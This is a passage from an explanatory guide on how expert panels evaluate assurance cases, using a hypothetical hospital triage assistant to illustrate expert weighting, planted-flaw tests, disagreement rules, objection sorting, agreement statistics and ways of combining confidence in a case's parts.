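| Weight | 94% | 2% | 4% |

For the statistician, *D* is 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, so her calibration score is exp(−0.69), or 0.50. The doctor's ranges are the most informative, but they miss so often that she gets almost no weight. The nurse's ranges never miss because they are very wide. In the full method, experts usually give a middle value as well as a range. The method also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff, which would probably exclude the doctor.

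The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges is easier and more common, but it tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. In 18 of the 33 studies, ranges averaged this way failed a statistical test of accuracy.

### Do performance weights work?

According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of those 33 studies. But the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results, so it doesn't show whether performance weights would do better on new questions.

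A direct test would compare the panel's answers with the true answers to the questions it was hired to answer, but the true answers are rarely available in time. Researchers instead use some of the seed questions, whose answers are already known, to set the experts' weights, and test the weighted judgements on the rest. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time and found that both performance weights and equal weights did significantly better than the single best expert.

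Leaving out one question slightly biases the test against performance weights. If an expert did badly on that question, removing it raises her weight for the very question she got wrong. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the questions instead of relying on one, and performance weights still came out ahead. As expected, they were less accurate than when the same questions were used both to set the weights and to test them.

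Performance weighting probably improves numerical estimates on average, but nearly all the supporting data comes from people who use the classical model. In the Australian aircraft study, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights after discussion. Weighting also cannot produce accuracy that none of the experts has, and in eight of the 33 studies no expert reached an acceptable level of calibration.

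A ten-question test can also misjudge an expert. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of true values has about a 15% chance of capturing the true value on nine or ten questions, and a perfectly calibrated expert has about a 7% chance of capturing it on seven or fewer. Studies in the 33-study collection averaged only about 11 seed questions each, because good ones are hard to write.

### What seed questions leave untested

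The hospital can write decent seed questions for S2 and S3. It has years of admissions records, and once somebody has counted last month's late hourly checks, it could ask what percentage were late. It can't do this for T, because nobody will know for years how often the assistant leaves an emergency unattended. Seed questions are often even harder to write for the claims in frontier AI safety cases, since the event in question may never have happened.

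W is a different kind of problem because it has no number to estimate. Noticing that nobody has to respond to a flag takes imagination and some suspicion, and a person can have both but still give very poor 90% ranges. Skill may not carry over even between sets of numerical questions. Cooke's 1988 study found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field. A test of ranges is unlikely to be a better guide to how well someone finds gaps in arguments.

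Weighting would also do harm here. Suppose the doctor with the 2% weight is the only evaluator who sees that a man could have a heart attack just after the nurse's check. Her objection is correct whatever she scored on the seed questions, so the hospital should not multiply it by 0.02. Performance weights are worth considering for numerical items if the hospital can find ten good seed questions. For argument steps, it should use seed questions only to give evaluators feedback, which might persuade the doctor to widen her ranges.

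### Planting flaws in a copy of the case

A more direct test is to put known flaws in a copy of a case and count how many the evaluators find. The test also guards against what Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call "probative blindness", where safety work gives people assurance it does not justify. A review that finds nothing wrong will reassure the hospital board, even if the reviewers could not have found a flaw.

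Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers, and the reviewers missed many of them. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* sent out a paper containing eight deliberate weaknesses. The 221 people who reviewed it found two on average, and 16% found none. The same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent emergency medicine reviewers a fake manuscript with ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that its results didn't support its conclusions. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers. Reviewers typically found about three, and training helped only slightly.

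Flaws may be easier or harder to find in an assurance case than in a manuscript. The triage evaluators have days instead of hours, and the questionnaire directs them to every step. But real cases are much longer than papers, and their evidence is spread over many documents. If each evaluator independently had a one-in-four chance of spotting a flaw, as Godlee's reviewers did on average, eight evaluators would catch it 90% of the time. Two would catch it only 44% of the time, and the hospital has only two evaluators for some items. These figures are optimistic because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot.

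The hospital could run its test like this:

1. Take a practice case of about the same size and type as the real one.
2. Ask somebody outside the panel, ideally an experienced assessor, to plant about a dozen flaws. She might swap in a test report for an older release, remove a necessary premise, delete a hazard, or change a total so that it no longer matches its table.
3. Tell the evaluators that the case contains planted flaws, but not how many or what kind.
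4. Have them review it alone, using the same sort of questionnaire and time limit as in the real review.
5. Count the planted flaws each person found, separately for each kind, and check their other objections as well.
6. Go through the answers with the evaluators before they start on the real case.

The planted flaws should never go into the working copy of the real case. One might remain in the version the hospital relies on, and the company would waste days answering objections to problems it didn't create. The evaluators' other objections matter because someone who objects to every box will find all the planted flaws but be useless as an evaluator. Some of those objections will also be about real flaws that the assessor missed.

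The results can give a rough estimate of how many flaws the panel has missed. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. Suppose the panel finds 8 of 12 planted flaws, or two-thirds, and also finds 20 genuine ones. If the genuine flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, there should be about 30, so the panel has missed about 10. With only 12 planted flaws, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 57. The estimate will be too low if planted flaws are easier to spot, which seems likely, since the assessor can only plant mistakes she can think of. The estimate is also for the practice case and can't be carried over directly to the real one.

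The results for each kind of flaw are probably more useful to the hospital than the total number found. If six evaluators notice the mismatched total but nobody notices the deleted hazard, the panel is checking what is on the page without thinking about what is missing. The facilitator can then give the open item more time or bring in somebody who is better at spotting omissions.

The same method could help settle the argument with Leveson. Researchers could give one group of evaluators a persuasive safety case with planted flaws. They could give another group only the system description and the evidence, and ask them to show that the system is unsafe. If the second group found many more of the dangers, that would strongly support Leveson's view of how reading a safety case affects reviewers. If the first group did as well or better, Rushby would be right that critics need an argument to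 attack. A dozen people per group might be enough to detect a large difference, and the experiment would cost far less than most safety cases.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Even a panel that finds every flaw is only worthwhile if finding flaws leads to fewer accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for evidence that safety cases improve safety and found very little. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method comes from, so the finding is uncomfortable for them. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews. Reports from big projects that used safety cases were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

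The evidence Wilkinson cites has similar limits. He draws on a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra for the British regulator. It found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. But the review collected perceived benefits and disadvantages, and opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture and were worth the cost.

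Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases are useless, since most safety activities have never been properly tested and safety cases are hard to test. Companies seldom publish them, accidents are rare, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice in different ways. A safety case also cannot realistically be neutral, because it always uses money and time that could have gone to other safety work. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with rival methods and explain how each is supposed to change what engineers do.

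Habli and colleagues use aircraft software as their example. Researchers would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. They would first check whether engineers understood the software's hazards better, then count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software but help with a new system that taxis an aircraft by itself. If they are right, a panel's effort is best spent on new technology, where there is the least evidence from past accidents.

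Later work has not supplied the missing evidence. Hawkins demonstrates his 2025 method on a simplified insulin pump. By the standard he and his colleagues set, such an example can explain a method but can't show that it works in industry. The CERN case is better evidence because it concerned a real machine and the team recorded the hours it spent and the doubts it had, but nobody spent the same 92 days on another method to compare what the two found.

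Expert panels are a plausible way to review assurance cases, but the supporting experiments used other tasks, so a hospital that commissions a panel should record what it changes. If the company adds a rule about who answers each flag because two evaluators rejected W, the hospital can point to a specific danger that the review removed. If the panel's sixty-four paid days change only the board's confidence, the hospital should spend the money on another night nurse next time.

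## Analysing the answers: agreement, disagreement and single objections

After the last round, the facilitator has a spreadsheet of ratings and several pages of reasons. She can use the ratings to decide which reasons to read first, but not to determine which are right.

Suppose the company has repaired its case since the first round, so that a nurse now goes to every flagged patient at once and reviews every unflagged one within ten minutes instead of an hour. The hospital has also added a ninth evaluator, a general practitioner. Everybody rates how well the case supports each item, from 1 ("I see no good reason to accept this") to 9 ("I would accept this as it stands"). Three of the items come out like this:

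| Item | Ratings | Mean | Median | Ratings of 1 to 3 | Ratings of 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: the assistant flagged emergencies in testing | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8.1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| S2: the test cases resemble real patients | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 5.7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| W: T follows from S1, S2 and S3 | 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7.3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The panel supports S1. If the facilitator looked only at medians, she would think it supported S2 and W about as strongly. The mean makes S2 look lukewarm, although only one evaluator gave it a lukewarm rating. The standard deviation doesn't help much, because it is about 2.4 for both S2 and W, even though the panel is divided on S2 and only one evaluator objects to W.

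### A rule for spotting a split

Doctors have a well-tested rule for this. In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for deciding which patients should have a given operation. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how a panel rates the operation for each type of patient from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The panellists rate alone, meet, and rate again, and nobody pushes them towards a consensus. A median of 7 to 9 means "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate".

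The rule adds a check for disagreement. A panel of nine disagrees if at least three members give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give one from 7 to 9. The item then counts as uncertain, whatever its median. S1 and W pass this check, but S2 has three low ratings and five high ones, so the facilitator should record it as uncertain despite its median of 7.

Researchers have used other definitions of disagreement, which can give different results. Under a stricter one, the panel disagrees whenever one member gives a 1 and another gives a 9. That definition would flag W but not S2, because nobody gave S2 a 1 or a 9. The hospital should therefore choose its definition before the answers arrive, or it may be tempted to pick the one that gives the result it wants.

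A newer test from Madrid works for a panel of any size. It takes the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a threshold:

2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from the middle of that gap to 5).

For S2, the percentiles are 3.8 and 7.6, so the gap is 3.8 and its midpoint is 5.7. The threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.7, or 3.4. The gap exceeds the threshold, so the panel also disagrees on S2 by this test. Fitch and colleagues report that the newer test seldom contradicts the older rule, and that investigators who examined the exceptions thought its results made more sense.

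### Finding out what a split is about

Some disagreements are real, and others occur because panellists are tired or have misread the question. Panellists may also be picturing different patients. One heart panel found that it had put patients with negative and inconclusive stress tests in a single category, although its members thought differently about the two groups. It then rated them separately.

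The facilitator can look for something similar in S2. Suppose the three low ratings come from the two night nurses and the emergency doctor, who compared the test cases with patients from weekend nights, while the others used a sample from the whole year. The facilitator splits the item into daytime and night-time patients, and everybody now rates the match at 7 or 8 for the day and 2 to 4 for the night. This resolves the disagreement, and the company learns that it needs test cases involving drunk, confused and exhausted people.

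If the evaluators still disagree after they have all looked at the same records, the disagreement is probably real. The report should then give both positions with their reasons.

### One objector against eight

W passes under the disagreement rule, and would pass however good the single objection was. The evaluator who gave W a 1, a night nurse, writes that nurses see the assistant's verdict before they see the patient, so their check is not independent of the assistant.

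An objection based on arithmetic is equally sound whether one evaluator raises it or all nine do. Suppose the assistant misses 5% of emergencies, and a nurse who hasn't seen its verdict misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.5% of emergencies. But a nurse who has just read "not urgent" may be inclined to agree. If she misses half of the emergencies that the assistant missed, both miss 2.5%, five times as many.

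The number of evaluators who agree is useful evidence on a matter of degree, such as how closely the test cases resemble patients, because each evaluator is estimating much the same thing. It is very little evidence when someone has raised a specific objection that the others can check, because even eight evaluators who all gave a rating of 8 may simply not have thought of that objection.

Lone objectors are often wrong too, so the objection needs testing. The facilitator should first make sure that the 1 isn't a slip, since panellists sometimes discover that they misread the scale. Fitch and colleagues advise against asking an outlier why she disagrees with everybody else. "What are your thoughts here?" gets the same information without putting her on the spot. After that, the procedure could be:

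1. The facilitator and the objector write the objection as a defeater, stating what is wrong, which part of the case it affects and why it matters.
2. The facilitator sends it to the whole panel and the company, without the objector's name.
3. Each evaluator answers it or accepts it in writing. An answer must give a fact, a page or an argument showing that the objection is false or makes no difference to T. "I still think the step is fine" is not an answer.
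4. The objector explains whether the answers satisfy her. If she is alone in rejecting them, somebody from outside the panel reads the exchange, so that one stubborn evaluator doesn't get a veto.
5. The facilitator marks the defeater as answered, accepted or open. W doesn't pass until somebody has answered it or the company has fixed the problem.

The emergency doctor might reply that the hospital trains nurses to examine every patient for themselves. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, which is about what nurses actually do at four in the morning. The statistician finds figures showing that nurses catch nine emergencies in ten, then notices that those nurses had not seen a verdict. The other night nurse accepts the objection. The company offers to hide the assistant's verdict until the nurse has recorded her own. This change would remove most of the problem, but eight people had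 been ready to approve W without it.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page form for recording objections, with six headings: what, when, who, why, where and how. Its authors drew up 16 criteria for the form from 46 papers. "Where" covers the conditions in which the objection applies, for example any shift on which the nurse's screen shows the verdict first. Without such limits, nobody can show that an objection is wrong. "How" covers what the developer did about the objection and what risk remains.

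They also want the card to preserve the replies, including those that led the panel to dismiss an objection. This is sensible because a dismissal may be wrong or may depend on a fact that later changes. Viger and colleagues, for example, wrongly dismissed two doubts about CERN's system. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on only two cases and left user studies for later. Sixteen criteria are also a lot for an evaluator with half a day left. "What", "where" and "why" should be enough for most objections, with a full card for any that could change the verdict.

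### Sorting written objections

Nine evaluators can easily produce sixty objections, many of them duplicates. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) sort objections, which they call defeaters, by what they attack. They illustrate this with an old philosophical example, the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. One objection is that Harry has renounced his citizenship, which makes the claim false. Another is that he was born in London, so the evidence is wrong, although he may still be British. A third is that his parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, in which case being born there doesn't make him British.

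| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the triage panel | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | "During the ward trial, a man with a stroke sat alone for an hour." | Records showing that somebody was with him, or a change to the system |
| Undermining | The evidence | "The company's own staff decided which test cases were emergencies." | Outside doctors classify the cases again |
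| Undercutting | The argument step | "Nurses see the assistant's verdict first." | Hiding the verdict until the nurse has recorded hers |

Sorting the objections is useful because each type needs a different response. For example, more tests won't answer the objection about the nurses, and improving the argument won't help the man with the stroke.

The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case contains all three types of objection. One rebuts the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, using the CrowdStrike outage as a counterexample. Another undermines the evidence for that claim. DeepMind had described its support as "threat modelling and examples", but according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it supplied only a short paragraph of analogy, with no formal threat model or worked example. The third undercuts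 the step from the argument to the headline claim, because the argument covered only scheming while the claim covered every kind of severe harm from misalignment.

An objection's type depends on which claim it is judged against. For example, the CrowdStrike outage rebuts a claim near the bottom of DeepMind's argument, which undermines the support for the claim above it. The facilitator can avoid double counting by recording each objection only at the lowest point it attacks.

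A long list of objections may need finer sorting. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) derived seven categories from six published safety arguments. One of them, contextual defeaters, covers hardware and software faults, human error, wrong settings, failed monitoring and the surroundings. If thirty of the panel's sixty objections concern human error and none concerns wrong settings, the facilitator might ask whether anybody has looked at the settings. Six arguments are a small base, and Gohar and colleagues say the categories can overlap, so it isn't worth arguing about where an objection belongs.

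### How far people agree about objections

Two people should sort the objections separately, and the facilitator can then measure how well they agree. Suppose they each decide whether to accept or reject 20 objections. Both accept the same 8 and reject the same 6. Of the other 6, each person accepts 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 14 out of 20, or 70%.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

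κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement one would expect by chance. Each person accepts 11 of the 20 objections (55%) and rejects 9 (45%). If they had decided at random in those proportions, they would both have accepted 0.55 × 0.55 of the objections and both rejected 0.45 × 0.45, so *p*ₑ is 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the two people have covered about two-fifths of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

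Safety experts mostly did worse than this in the closest available study. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed ratings of 171 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for CERN's machine protection system. (The paper's counts for the two cases, 75 and 97, add up to 172.) Two reviewers had independently scored three parts of each defeater as 0 (absent or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). Their kappas were:

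| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where in the case it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

In both cases, the reviewers agreed best about where the flaw was and worst about whether the reason for it was any good. The negative figure looks worse than it is. The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 reasons, or 56%, but both gave 2 to most of them, so chance alone would have produced 57%. Kappa is harsh when nearly all the answers are alike. Still, two safety experts gave different scores to 33 reasons out of 75. (The paper also contains kappas as low as −0.50, but these cover only defeaters on which the reviewers had already disagreed.)

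Rohlinger and colleagues take the low agreement as an argument for automated scoring, but it is also a reason not to let one person decide which objections the panel will see. The reviewers were judging whether an objection was specific and reasonable, which is roughly what a facilitator does when she discards the weak ones. If two people screen the objections and either can keep one, fewer good objections will be discarded. The reviewers were not asked whether the objections were correct, so the study can't show how well experts agree about that.

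Cohen's kappa is for two people who put the same things into categories. The triage panel has nine people, an ordered scale and some blank answers, so it needs Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

With ratings from 1 to 9, *D*ₒ can be the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set. An 8 and a 2 therefore count as a much larger disagreement than an 8 and a 7. Blank answers are left out.

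For S1, S2 and W together, alpha is about 0.16, which is low. Three items are too few for a serious estimate, but they show that alpha can be a misleading target. If the night nurse had given W an 8, like most of her colleagues, alpha would have been 0.35, but the panel would have lost its most useful objection.

### Agreement among people with the same training

High agreement can also reflect a shared background. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain, one of chiropractors only and the other of chiropractors and medical doctors. Fitch and colleagues, drawing on this study and another, report that single-discipline panels generally approve a procedure for more types of patient than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the doctors who perform the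 procedure consistently rate it highest, and primary care doctors rate it lowest.

Nine machine learning engineers might agree about a case for an AI model because they share a professional background. The facilitator can check for this by comparing ratings within and between professions. If the doctors all give an item 8 and the nurses all give it 3, each group's agreement is weak evidence that the group is right. It is more useful for the facilitator to ask what each group might know that the other doesn't.

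### Blanks and changed ratings

When an item has missing ratings, the facilitator should report how many people rated it, how many said they were not competent to judge it, and how many gave no answer. She should never fill in a missing rating with a 5 or the panel's average.

Unanswered questions can hide disagreement. Suppose the evaluator who gave S2 a 2 and one of those who gave it a 3 had left it blank instead. The remaining ratings would be 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, which still have a median of 7 but no longer count as disagreement, so S2 would pass. The hospital can check for this by filling the blanks with 1s and then with 9s. If the result changes, as it does here, the hospital needs those answers or another competent judge.

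This check is for evaluators who could have judged the item but didn't. An evaluator who says she isn't competent has given a valid answer, and the facilitator should leave her out of the count. The panel for that item is then smaller, which affects the disagreement rule. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the usual thresholds: three ratings at each end of the scale for panels of 8 to 10, four for 11 to 13 and five for 14 to 16. Smaller groups can use the Madrid test, but with only two or three competent judges no formula is much use, so the report should print their ratings and reasons in full.

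With an even number of ratings, the median can also fall between two categories, for instance at 6.5. Medical panels usually round up, which favours the doctor's freedom to operate, but a panel judging safety should round down.

Evaluators have to explain every rating they change between rounds, because both learning and conformity can increase agreement. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, found that agreement increased when a Dutch panel rated 1,126 types of heart patient a second time. The facilitator should list every evaluator who moved from one third of the scale to another, and in which direction.

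She should also watch for corrections that all go one way, as in Anthropic's staff survey. In 1996 a Spanish heart panel met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 classifications. It changed some of the classifications, nearly always towards approval. The changes may have been right, but a panel's report should disclose such a pattern.

### Would another panel say the same?

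NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014, its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

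In 2021 the two committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have differed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the 23% to 16%. But the committees disagreed on 24 papers even though each was unanimous, so one panel's unanimity doesn't guarantee that another panel will agree.

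Discussion didn't bring the two committees much closer. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 at first and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. The committees agreed least about ethical concerns, which resemble objections raised by only one member of a panel. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

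An assurance panel's verdicts may be more repeatable than those of conference reviewers, because conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is interesting and have room for only about a quarter of submissions. Medical panels are probably a better comparison. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) had three separate panels of nine rate the same scenarios by the RAND/UCLA method. The panels agreed on whether heart operations were inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios, but kappa was only 0.52, presumably because few scenarios were inappropriate. For hysterectomy, agreement was 70% to 88% and kappa was 0.51. Kappa was much higher, at 0.83, for judgements of which heart operations were necessary.

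When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%. Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method works best where the panel has solid scientific evidence to extrapolate from, which is discouraging for anyone reviewing a new kind of AI system. However, they also describe a 1984 panel that rated an operation on the neck arteries when only one randomised trial existed. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 types of patient and refuted none.

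A repeat panel might also miss the objection to W. If one in nine qualified people would notice that nurses see the verdict first, a new panel of nine has about a 35% chance of including nobody who would notice. The hospital can't afford a second full panel, but it could pay two or three new readers for a day each to look for objections to W and S3, where a mistake would do the most harm. They would do this before seeing what the first panel wrote.

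## Combining judgements on the parts into a verdict on the whole

The panel has judged the parts of the triage case, but the hospital asked about T. The panel can require every part to pass, or it can turn the ratings into numbers and calculate a confidence for T. The best approach is to do both in that order and treat the number as a rough guide.

### Requiring every part to pass

Suppose an item passes if its median rating is at least 7, the evaluators don't disagree under the rule for spotting a split, and no defeater against it is still open. S1 passes, and suppose S3 does too. S2 passes for daytime patients but fails for night-time ones, and W can't pass while nurses see the assistant's verdict before they see the patient. T therefore fails, no matter how good the evidence for S1 is.

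In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) mark a claim as unsupported, rather than false, if anything it depends on is unsupported or has an unanswered defeater. They apply this rule at every level up to the top claim.

Under the pass rule, the panel can pass a narrower version of T if the company hides the assistant's verdict until the nurse has recorded her own, and the hospital uses the assistant only by day. The case doesn't have to be perfect to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby let a known doubt remain if the assessors accept it openly and can justify treating its risk as insignificant.

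The weakness of the pass rule is that small doubts add up unnoticed. The triage case has eight parts besides its four claims. An evaluator who is 95% sure of each part would probably pass all eight, but if her doubts are unrelated, the chance that all eight are right is only 66%. The rule also gives the same result whether a case passes every item barely or easily, a difference that would matter to a hospital choosing between a one-week trial and permanent use.

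### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

The simplest calculation is the product rule. If T is true whenever S1, S2, S3 and W all hold, then

confidence in T = P(S1) × P(S2) × P(S3) × P(W).

With 95% for each, confidence in T is about 81%.

The product rule assumes that the four claims are independent. The probability that S1 and S2 are both true is P(S1) × P(S2 | S1), where the second term is the probability of S2 given that S1 is true. The product rule replaces that term with P(S2), which is correct only if the truth of S1 does not affect the probability of S2. In the triage case, both might depend on the same admissions records. Suppose an evaluator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 81%. If only a fault in the records could make either claim false, and it would make both false, the chance is 90%. If at most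 one of them could be false, it is 80%.

The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need this assumption. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, and the doubt in T is at most the sum of the doubts in its parts. Four doubts of 5% add up to 20%, so confidence in T is at least 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, derive the rule from the fact that the chance of at least one part being wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The two rules give similar answers when the doubts are small, but with 80% confidence in each of the four parts, the product rule gives 41% and the sum-of-doubts rule only 20%.

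Both rules set a high standard for the parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried them on a fragment of an argument that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment claimed that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had three subclaims: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would update the safety case within five days, and the system would be offline within one more day. Each subclaim had its own evidence and a side condition on that evidence, which made six components. The seventh was the condition under which the three subclaims were enough.

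With illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90% for the seven components, the product rule gave about 17%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the other rule gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%, giving every component the same probability *p*:

- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927.
- Sum of doubts: 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929.

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence, and these components are only a small piece of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach, and add that 95% may be too low for high-risk systems. The sum-of-doubts bound does not assume independence, although they write that it does. Under the product rule, a case with 70 pieces of evidence, like the one for CERN's machine protection system, would need about 99.93% confidence in each piece, even if every argument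 step were certain.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how quickly confidence falls in an argument with many levels. If every claim depends on three subclaims and a side condition, and everything at the bottom has 99% confidence, then confidence is 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, about half at the third and under 8% at the fourth.

Under both rules, a company can also raise its score by leaving claims out. If it adds a claim that patients stay safe when the network goes down, and supports it at 95%, its score for T falls, and deleting the claim restores the score. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and reply that deleting a branch breaks the argument step above it, unless the branch was redundant. They are right, but somebody has to notice the broken step, because the calculation doesn't check for it.

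### What a given confidence is worth

A confidence of 90% in T measures how likely T is to be true, not the share of emergencies that the hospital will attend to. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny and adds that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, which measures the forecast's reliability rather than the amount of sunshine.

If the hospital wants a rate, Bloomfield and Rushby would put it in the claim, for example "the department leaves fewer than one emergency in 1,000 unattended", and have the company argue for that. Including a rate would improve T even if the hospital didn't want one, since no hospital can promise never to miss anyone.

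Confidence does affect the risk, though. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that never suffers a critical failure unless it has a dangerous fault. Then

probability of failure = probability of failure if faulty × (1 − confidence that it has no such fault).

Suppose testing shows that even a faulty triage arrangement would leave no more than one emergency in 100 unattended. If the panel is 90% confident that there is no dangerous fault, the chance that the next emergency goes unattended is at most 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With 41% confidence, it is at most about six in 1,000. The hospital can therefore make up for limited confidence with more testing, which may be cheaper than another month of discussion.

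### Keeping disbelief apart from missing evidence

Cyra and Górski turn the answers on their two-part scale into numbers with Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that a single probability can't replace, because it keeps disbelief apart from missing evidence. The decisions become 0 (rejectable), 1/3 (opposable), 2/3 (tolerable) and 1 (acceptable). The confidence levels run from 0 (lack of confidence) to 1 (for sure) in steps of 0.2. Then

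belief = confidence × decision

plausibility = 1 − confidence × (1 − decision).

Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and disbelief is the weight of evidence against it. Plausibility is 1 − disbelief. Uncertainty is plausibility minus belief, the share that new evidence could still shift to belief or disbelief.

The statistician and the night nurse both rated the test report's support for S1 as tolerable. The statistician's confidence was very high (0.8), which gives a belief of 0.53, a disbelief of 0.27 and an uncertainty of 0.20. The nurse's confidence was very low (0.2), which gives a belief of 0.13, a disbelief of 0.07 and an uncertainty of 0.80.

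How to combine such judgements depends on how the premises support the conclusion. Cyra and Górski distinguish four kinds of support, which they illustrate with a health information service and with medical check-ups:

| Support | Their example | Effect of a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Data from a home device are reliable if the device and its connection are | The conclusion is false |
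| Sufficient | The data are valid because the device meets a European directive, and meeting it implies validity | Nothing follows about the conclusion |
| Complementary | Three specialists each examine a different part of the patient | The conclusion loses some support |
| Alternative | A person's fitness and a full set of examinations each show that he is healthy | The other argument still stands |

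Write B for belief, Pl for plausibility, D for disbelief and U for uncertainty. For a conclusion *c* with argument step *w* and premises 1 to *n*, the rules are:

- Necessary: B(*c*) = B(*w*) × B₁ × … × Bₙ, and Pl(*c*) = 1 − B(*w*) × (1 − Pl₁ × … × Plₙ).
- Sufficient: B(*c*) is the same, but Pl(*c*) = 1, so a failed premise can never count against the conclusion.
- Complementary: B(*c*) is B(*w*) times a weighted average of the premises' beliefs, and D(*c*) is B(*w*) times the same weighted average of their disbeliefs.
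- Alternative, for two separate arguments: B(*c*) = B₁B₂ + B₁U₂ + B₂U₁, and D(*c*) = D₁D₂ + D₁U₂ + D₂U₁.

The alternative rule multiplies belief in one argument by disbelief in the other and counts the product as uncertainty. If one argument is "for sure acceptable" and the other "for sure rejectable", the result is a complete lack of confidence.

Now suppose the company has dealt with the objections, and the panel rates S1, S2, S3 and W each as acceptable with very high confidence. Each then has a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of zero. Under either the necessary or the sufficient rule, belief in T is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and plausibility is 1. The nearest phrase on the scale is "acceptable with low confidence", which would surprise a hospital board that had seen all four parts rated with very high confidence.

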